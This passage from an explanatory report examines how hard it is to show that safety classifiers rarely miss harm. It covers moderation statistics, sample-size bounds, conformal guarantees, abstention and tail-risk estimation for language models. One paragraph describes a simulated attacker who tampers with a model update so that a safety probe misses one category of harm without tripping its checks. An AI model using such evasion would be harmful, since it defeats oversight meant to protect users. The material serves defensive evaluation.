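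Precision would be a better test. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the company's first worldwide precision figures, which were more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. If precision rose from 85%, the middle of Meta's earlier estimate, to 91%, mistakes per removal fell by 40%. For total mistakes to fall by 75%, Meta would also have had to remove less than half as much content. This estimate is rough because the 75% figure covers the United States, while the precision figures are worldwide.

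Changes in prevalence give some idea of what happened to misses. Violent and graphic content on Facebook changed the most.

| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January–March 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples |
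| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The share roughly tripled in 18 months, but the higher thresholds may account for only a small part of the rise. Meta partly attributed the first increase to them and gave other reasons for the later ones. When reviewers start labelling samples differently, measured prevalence changes even if users see the same posts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company would begin using AI to help measure prevalence, another change of this kind. The report also disclosed a bug that briefly more than doubled the number of false alarms in late 2025.

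Other kinds of content changed less. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025. Nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% between late 2025 and mid-2026. Meta credits this drop to language models that found content its earlier systems had missed.

### Deciding who is a child

Some platforms also use classifiers to estimate a user's age, for instance from account activity or a photograph of their face, and the estimate can determine which other safeguards apply. When Meta reduced automatic enforcement in 2025, it said it would continue to hide bullying and some other harmful content from teenagers. A 15-year-old misclassified as an adult would lose that protection, however good the bullying filter is. If age prediction recognised 90% of teenagers and the filter caught 80% of bullying posts, only 72% of the bullying aimed at teenagers would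 be hidden from them.

In the last quarter of 2025, TikTok removed 23.9 million accounts that it suspected of belonging to children under 13, according to Review Central ME's *TikTok removes over 11.7 million violative videos*. Like the removal figures above, this number counts decisions, whether or not they were correct. Estimating the errors would require knowing how many of those account holders were 13 or older, and how many children under 13 kept their accounts.

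Errors are hardest to avoid near the age limit. Suppose software estimates age with a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 years. With a threshold of 18, it would classify 34% of people aged exactly 17 as adults and 21% of people aged exactly 20 as minors. Raising the threshold to 21 would reduce the share of these 17-year-olds classified as adults to 5%, but it would increase the share of the 20-year-olds classified as minors to 66%.

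A platform can make such false alarms less harmful by letting adults prove their age with an identity document. It could also restrict access by default, treating every user as a child until they prove otherwise. That would protect the children the software misses, but adults who lack documents or are unwilling to hand them over would lose access to anything reserved for adults.

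## How can anyone show that a constraint classifier rarely misses?

A few hundred trials are enough to measure how well most systems pursue a goal. If a component succeeds in 320 of 400 trials, its true success rate is probably between 76% and 84%, and few decisions depend on where in that range it lies. Testers often need to know a constraint classifier's miss rate much more precisely, because one miss in 100 may be unacceptable while one in 10,000 is fine.

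### How many harmful cases a test needs

Suppose a classifier's miss rate is *a*, and a tester tries it on *n* independent harmful cases. The chance that it catches all of them is (1 − *a*)^*n*. If it does catch them all, the tester can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below *a* as long as that chance is at most 5%, which requires

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *a*).

For small miss rates, this is about three divided by *a*. Every miss during the test raises the number of cases needed.

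| Miss rate to rule out | Cases needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |

A classifier also needs a true miss rate far below the claimed one to be likely to pass the test. If its true miss rate were just under 0.1%, it would get through 2,995 cases without a miss only about 5% of the time. To have a 90% chance of doing so, it would need a rate of about one in 28,000.

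The story filter that Ziegler and colleagues built missed two of 2,447 injuries, or 0.08%, but the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 0.3%. The researchers needed labels for 100,033 examples to find those injuries. Showing in the same way that the miss rate is below 0.01% would take about 1.2 million labelled examples, even if the filter missed none of the injuries. If only one example in 10,000 were harmful, it would take about 300 million.

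The formula also requires the cases to be independent. Three thousand rewordings of one dangerous request, or 3,000 photographs of one eagle, provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent cases.

It is hard to show that a constraint classifier rarely misses because the requirement is strict, not because the classifier must prevent harm. Testing a payment system that must complete 99.99% of transfers takes as many trials as testing a filter that must stop 99.99% of attacks. But the payment system may process that many transfers in an hour, while the filter's developers may never see that many real attacks.

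Engineers faced this problem long before AI filters existed. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered aircraft software that may fail at most about once in a billion hours. By the formula above, showing this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 300 years with 1,000 copies running day and night. They argued that running several independently written programs side by side doesn't avoid the problem, because nobody could feasibly test whether the programs fail independently.

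Kalra and Paddock (2016) did a similar calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident. A fleet of 100 cars driving at 25 miles per hour around the clock would need about 12.5 years, and a software update during that time could make the earlier miles less relevant.

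### Why harmful cases are hard to collect

Some harmful cases cannot be staged. Researchers can drive a car at a dummy, but they can't send children into the road or release eagles in front of spinning blades. They can write their own requests for weapons instructions, but these may differ from the ones real attackers send.

Once a classifier is in use, it also removes some of the evidence about its errors. Suppose a filter stops 1,000 acts and allows 99,000, and investigators later find that five of the allowed acts did harm. If 500 of the stopped acts would have been harmful, the filter missed five of 505 harmful acts, or about 1%. If only ten would have been harmful, it missed five of 15, or 33%. Nobody can tell from the records which case is true, because nobody sees what a stopped act would have done. The investigators may also have failed to find some harms among the allowed acts.

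A bank can get around this by approving a small random sample of the card payments its classifier would refuse and checking how many are fraudulent. That would be reckless with a filter for weapons instructions. Testers can also run the classifier without letting it act, as at the Californian wind farm where IdentiFlight's stop orders were only virtual. This shows the outcome of every act, but it leaves the animals or people unprotected during the test.

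### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A classifier whose threshold is set to miss 5% of a sample of harmful cases may miss more than 5% of all harmful cases, because a sample is as likely to make the classifier look slightly too good as slightly too bad. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) set a threshold this way on each of 1,000 simulated data sets, and only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate below 5%.

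*Neyman-Pearson classification* caps the rate of the more serious error, here missed harm, and makes the other error as rare as possible within that cap. Tong and colleagues' version works with any classifier that produces scores. The developer keeps some harmful cases out of training, scores them, and picks the least cautious threshold that keeps the chance of exceeding the cap below a chosen level. If the cap and that level are both 5%, the threshold must catch all of 59 reserved cases, but it can miss 38 of 1,000, or 3.8%. The extra cases allow a smaller safety margin, which reduces false alarms. The cap holds even for a poor classifier, but such a classifier will meet it only by stopping many harmless acts.

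Tong and colleagues applied the method to forecasts of mass killings by governments. Of their 6,365 records, 60 preceded such a killing, and they used half of those 60 for training. With the other 30, no one could guarantee a miss rate below about 7% at 90% confidence. They suggested capping the miss rate at 20%, because a stricter cap would have raised false alarms in more than about 40% of the records that did not precede a killing.

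*Conformal risk control* gives a weaker guarantee but needs fewer cases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, cap the average of any loss that falls as the threshold becomes more cautious. For misses, the developer picks the least cautious threshold that satisfies

(misses + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *a*,

where *n* is the number of harmful cases in the sample. The added 1 treats the next case as a miss, in case it is one. A cap of 0.1% therefore needs only 999 cases with no misses, compared with 2,995 for the Neyman-Pearson method at 95% confidence.

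Conformal risk control guarantees a miss rate of at most 0.1% on average over all the samples that the developer might have drawn. A threshold set from any one sample of 999 cases has about a 37% chance (0.999^999) of a true miss rate above 0.1%. A regulator approving many devices might accept a guarantee about the average, but a hospital would want to know the miss rate of the device it uses.

An average also doesn't show how the misses are distributed. Angelopoulos and colleagues used their method to outline polyps (growths in the gut) in medical images, with a 10% limit on the average share of a polyp's area that the software missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87%. Software that outlined nine polyps perfectly and missed the tenth entirely would also meet the limit.

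### A safety classifier tested while it acts

*Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds a guarantee into the choice of each action. In the main experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. A classifier predicted whether each possible action would lead to a collision within the next 60 actions. The system removed the actions it rated too risky and chose among the rest. If none remained, the robot braked or stood still.

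The system estimated the risk from ten million labelled cases, half of them unsafe. The same cases also helped train the classifier, which would normally make its error rate look too low. To compensate, Kim and colleagues assumed a small change in a case can change the classifier's output only by a limited amount. They counted a case as a possible error if any output within that range would be wrong. The more densely the data covers the situations the robot can meet, the smaller this correction needs to be.

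The robot collided three times in ten million actions. A standard method that did about as well on the goal collided 1,000 to 3,000 times. If collisions were independent, the 95% upper limit for the new system would be about eight in ten million, so the improvement is far too large to be luck. But three in ten million is a rate per action, and a miss rate would have to be measured per dangerous encounter. The experiment was possible only because a simulator could supply five million unsafe cases without hurting anybody.

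Kim and colleagues prove that the number of cases needed to bring both kinds of error below *α* is at most proportional to *α*^(−2*d*), where *d* is the number of measurements the classifier receives. Halving *α* multiplies this upper bound by four if the classifier receives one measurement, and by about a million if it receives ten. The number actually needed may be much lower, but the proof gives little reassurance about cameras or language models, which take in thousands of numbers.

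They also tested the framework on a language model, using labels from the Safe RLHF cost model instead of from people. A guarantee based on those labels limits how often the system outputs answers that the cost model classifies as harmful. It doesn't cover harmful answers that the cost model misclassifies as safe.

### When future cases differ from the test

All these guarantees assume that future cases will resemble the test cases. The stricter the cap on the miss rate, the smaller the change in the cases that can break it. Suppose a classifier misses 0.1% of harmful cases. If one harmful case in 1,000 is later of a new kind that it always misses, its miss rate doubles to about 0.2%.

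Larger changes do more damage. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) set limits on the error rates of language models that answered questions and extracted information from text. Kotte used one data set to choose a threshold for when each model should answer, then tested it on another. In 16 such transfers, all with models whose normal error rate was above the limit, the error rate among the answers exceeded the limit 14 times. A method that adjusted the threshold after each error failed in the same 14. When conditions changed gradually, that method cut violations from 60% to 4%.

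A monitor that received feedback on whether each answer was right wrongly certified none of the 16 transfers. Such feedback can therefore show that a guarantee no longer holds, but a constraint classifier rarely gets feedback this complete.

Some methods stay within their error limits mainly by not answering. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested methods on medical and mathematical questions, ordered to make the methods exceed those limits. A fixed threshold broke its limit in 14 of 16 settings. Conformal risk control never answered in nine settings and broke its limit in four of the other seven. The paper's own method never broke its limit, but it also gave no answers in nine settings. That method relies on a checker that can determine whether each answer was right.

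Attackers break the assumption more directly, because they deliberately search for cases unlike the ones the classifier catches. Conformal risk control can allow for this if the developer knows every change an attacker might make. The developer then counts a test case as a miss if any of those changes would get it past the classifier. This is feasible for small changes to the pixels of an image, but nobody can list every way to reword a request.

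An attacker might also tamper with the system around the classifier. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls an update to the language model beneath a safety probe. In three of five runs, the attacker made the probe miss many more prompts in one category of harm without triggering checks on its ranking or false-alarm rate. Running stored harmful prompts from each category through the updated model exposed all of these attacks. A developer who has collected harmful cases therefore has good reason to keep them and rerun them after each update.

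### Referring uncertain cases

A classifier can make fewer errors if it decides only the cases it is confident about and refers the rest to a person. This is called *abstention*. If a classifier gets 24 of 100 cases wrong and the target is a 10% error rate, it has to refer at least 16. Even if all 16 are errors, eight remain among the other 84. In general, Kotte shows that to bring an error rate *μ* down to a target *α*, the classifier must refer at least

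(*μ* − *α*) / (1 − *α*)

of all cases. It reaches this minimum only if every case it refers is an error. Real classifiers refer many correct decisions too, because their confidence is an imperfect guide to their errors.

Hu measured how much abstention helped six language models used as content moderators. Each model decided only the half of the cases it was most confident about. The table shows four of the models, and its last column uses Kotte's formula to give the share of cases each would have needed to refer if it could have identified exactly which of its decisions were wrong.

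| Model | Errors, random half | Errors, most confident half | Smallest possible referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | 10% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | 10% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 33.2% | 20% |

The best model cut its errors by two thirds, but it had to refer half of its cases to do so. With perfect confidence scores, it would have needed to refer only a tenth. Its remaining error rate of 4.4% is far too high for a strict constraint. The figures also combine misses with false alarms, so they don't show how many harmful posts the model confidently allowed.

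Faulkner and colleagues used a second AI model to decide which of a guard model's decisions needed human review. With errors limited to 10%, only about 36% of Qwen3Guard's decisions could be accepted without review. When the second model received only a compressed version of each prompt, designed to protect users' privacy, that share fell below 2%.

Abstention works much better in breast cancer screening. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* (the Norwegian screening study) found that the 70% of examinations with the lowest risk scores contained only 1.8% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, so in principle radiologists could have read only the other 30% and still found 98.2% of those cancers. But these figures exclude cancers that radiologists missed. The system's AUROC was 0.98 for cancers found at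 screening and 0.93 when the study also counted cancers that appeared before the next screening. Some of those may have been too small to see, but others were probably visible and missed.

An AI system's misses should be compared with those of radiologists reading the same examinations. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, an AI system ruled out 85,220 examinations, including 223 of women with breast cancer. Radiologists had missed 82 of those cancers, so relying on the AI would have lost 141 detections, equal to 0.17% of the examinations it ruled out. The AI did not rule out another 66 examinations in which radiologists had missed cancer. If radiologists found 70% of these cancers when they had fewer images to read, the net loss would fall to 95 detections.

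Referral works only if reviewers have time to look carefully. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) tested a guard model on 125 deliberately difficult actions by AI agents. The model caught every dangerous action only when it flagged nearly every harmless one too. The paper found that referring everything was not the safest policy, because reviewers tire. The best share to refer depended on how much they could handle. The reviewers were simulated, but alert fatigue in hospitals is good reason to take the result seriously.

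A system can also respond to uncertainty with a safe fallback, as Kim and colleagues' robot does when it brakes. If the fallback is just to stop the act, abstaining is equivalent to lowering the threshold and causes the same increase in false alarms.

### Making rare failures more common

Testers can sometimes estimate how often a rare failure occurs without waiting for one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses *importance sampling* to do this for language models. The researchers alter the model's internal computations so that it gives harmful answers more often, collect answers from this unsafe version, and correct for the alteration when they count failures. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure.

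Suppose the original model gives harmful answers one time in 10,000 and the unsafe version one time in ten. A sample of 500 answers from the original would probably contain no harmful ones. A sample of 500 from the unsafe version would contain about 50. Each counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer, so the estimate for the original would be 0.05 in 500, or one in 10,000. In Angell and colleagues' tests, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than questioning the original model directly.

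They also showed why one answer per request is a poor test. When they sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B once each, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they sent each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. A second AI model judged the answers, and its mistakes could account for some of this increase. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. Its error rate was probably lower, because it flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of requests to another model, Olmo-3-7B.

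The estimates apply only to the exact wording tested. The model Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes roughly once in a million tries, but it gave one 19% of the time when the question was reworded with the same meaning. Importance sampling also requires access to the model's internals, and it can underestimate the risk if the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of harmful answer that the original can give. Angell and colleagues measured language models without a separate filter, but a developer could apply the method to a filtered system by counting only the harmful answers that the filter passes.

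### Extrapolating to rarer failures

The forecasts that Jones and colleagues made from small samples of requests depend on the assumption that −ln *p* shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold, where *p* is the probability that the riskiest request produces a harmful answer.

For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 requests succeeds 0.1% of the time and the riskiest of 1,000 succeeds 1% of the time. Then −ln *p* falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 10,000 will succeed about 4.6% of the time, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 13%. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten riskiest requests in the test, so a few unusual requests can distort the forecast.

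In tests using requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, forecasts for the riskiest request were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

Most of these tests used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but ignores other ways of giving the same instructions. Angell and colleagues instead estimated the probability of any harmful answer. They used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risks among the other 70%, and the predictions were fairly accurate. But they extrapolated to only about twice as many requests, and both groups came from the same source.

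Both methods assume that future requests will resemble the tested ones, so they can't predict a new kind of failure, such as a jailbreak that makes every request more likely to succeed.

### What attackers can and cannot show

Adversarial testers look for those new failures directly. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, and developers can often fix it. If no attack succeeds, the result shows only that particular people, with particular tools and limited time, did not find a weakness. Jones and colleagues add that a search can turn up failures too rare to matter in ordinary use.

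Very low failure rates are hard to measure, so Ziegler and colleagues timed how long contractors took to find a failure in their story filter. These times are useful for comparing two filters under the same attack, but, like the attack results for Anthropic's filters, they don't give a miss rate.

Forecasts can help testers decide where to search. Jones and colleagues used theirs to choose between a cheap language model that could write many attacks and an expensive one that could write fewer but better attacks. Following the forecasts led to the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were correct 79% of the time.
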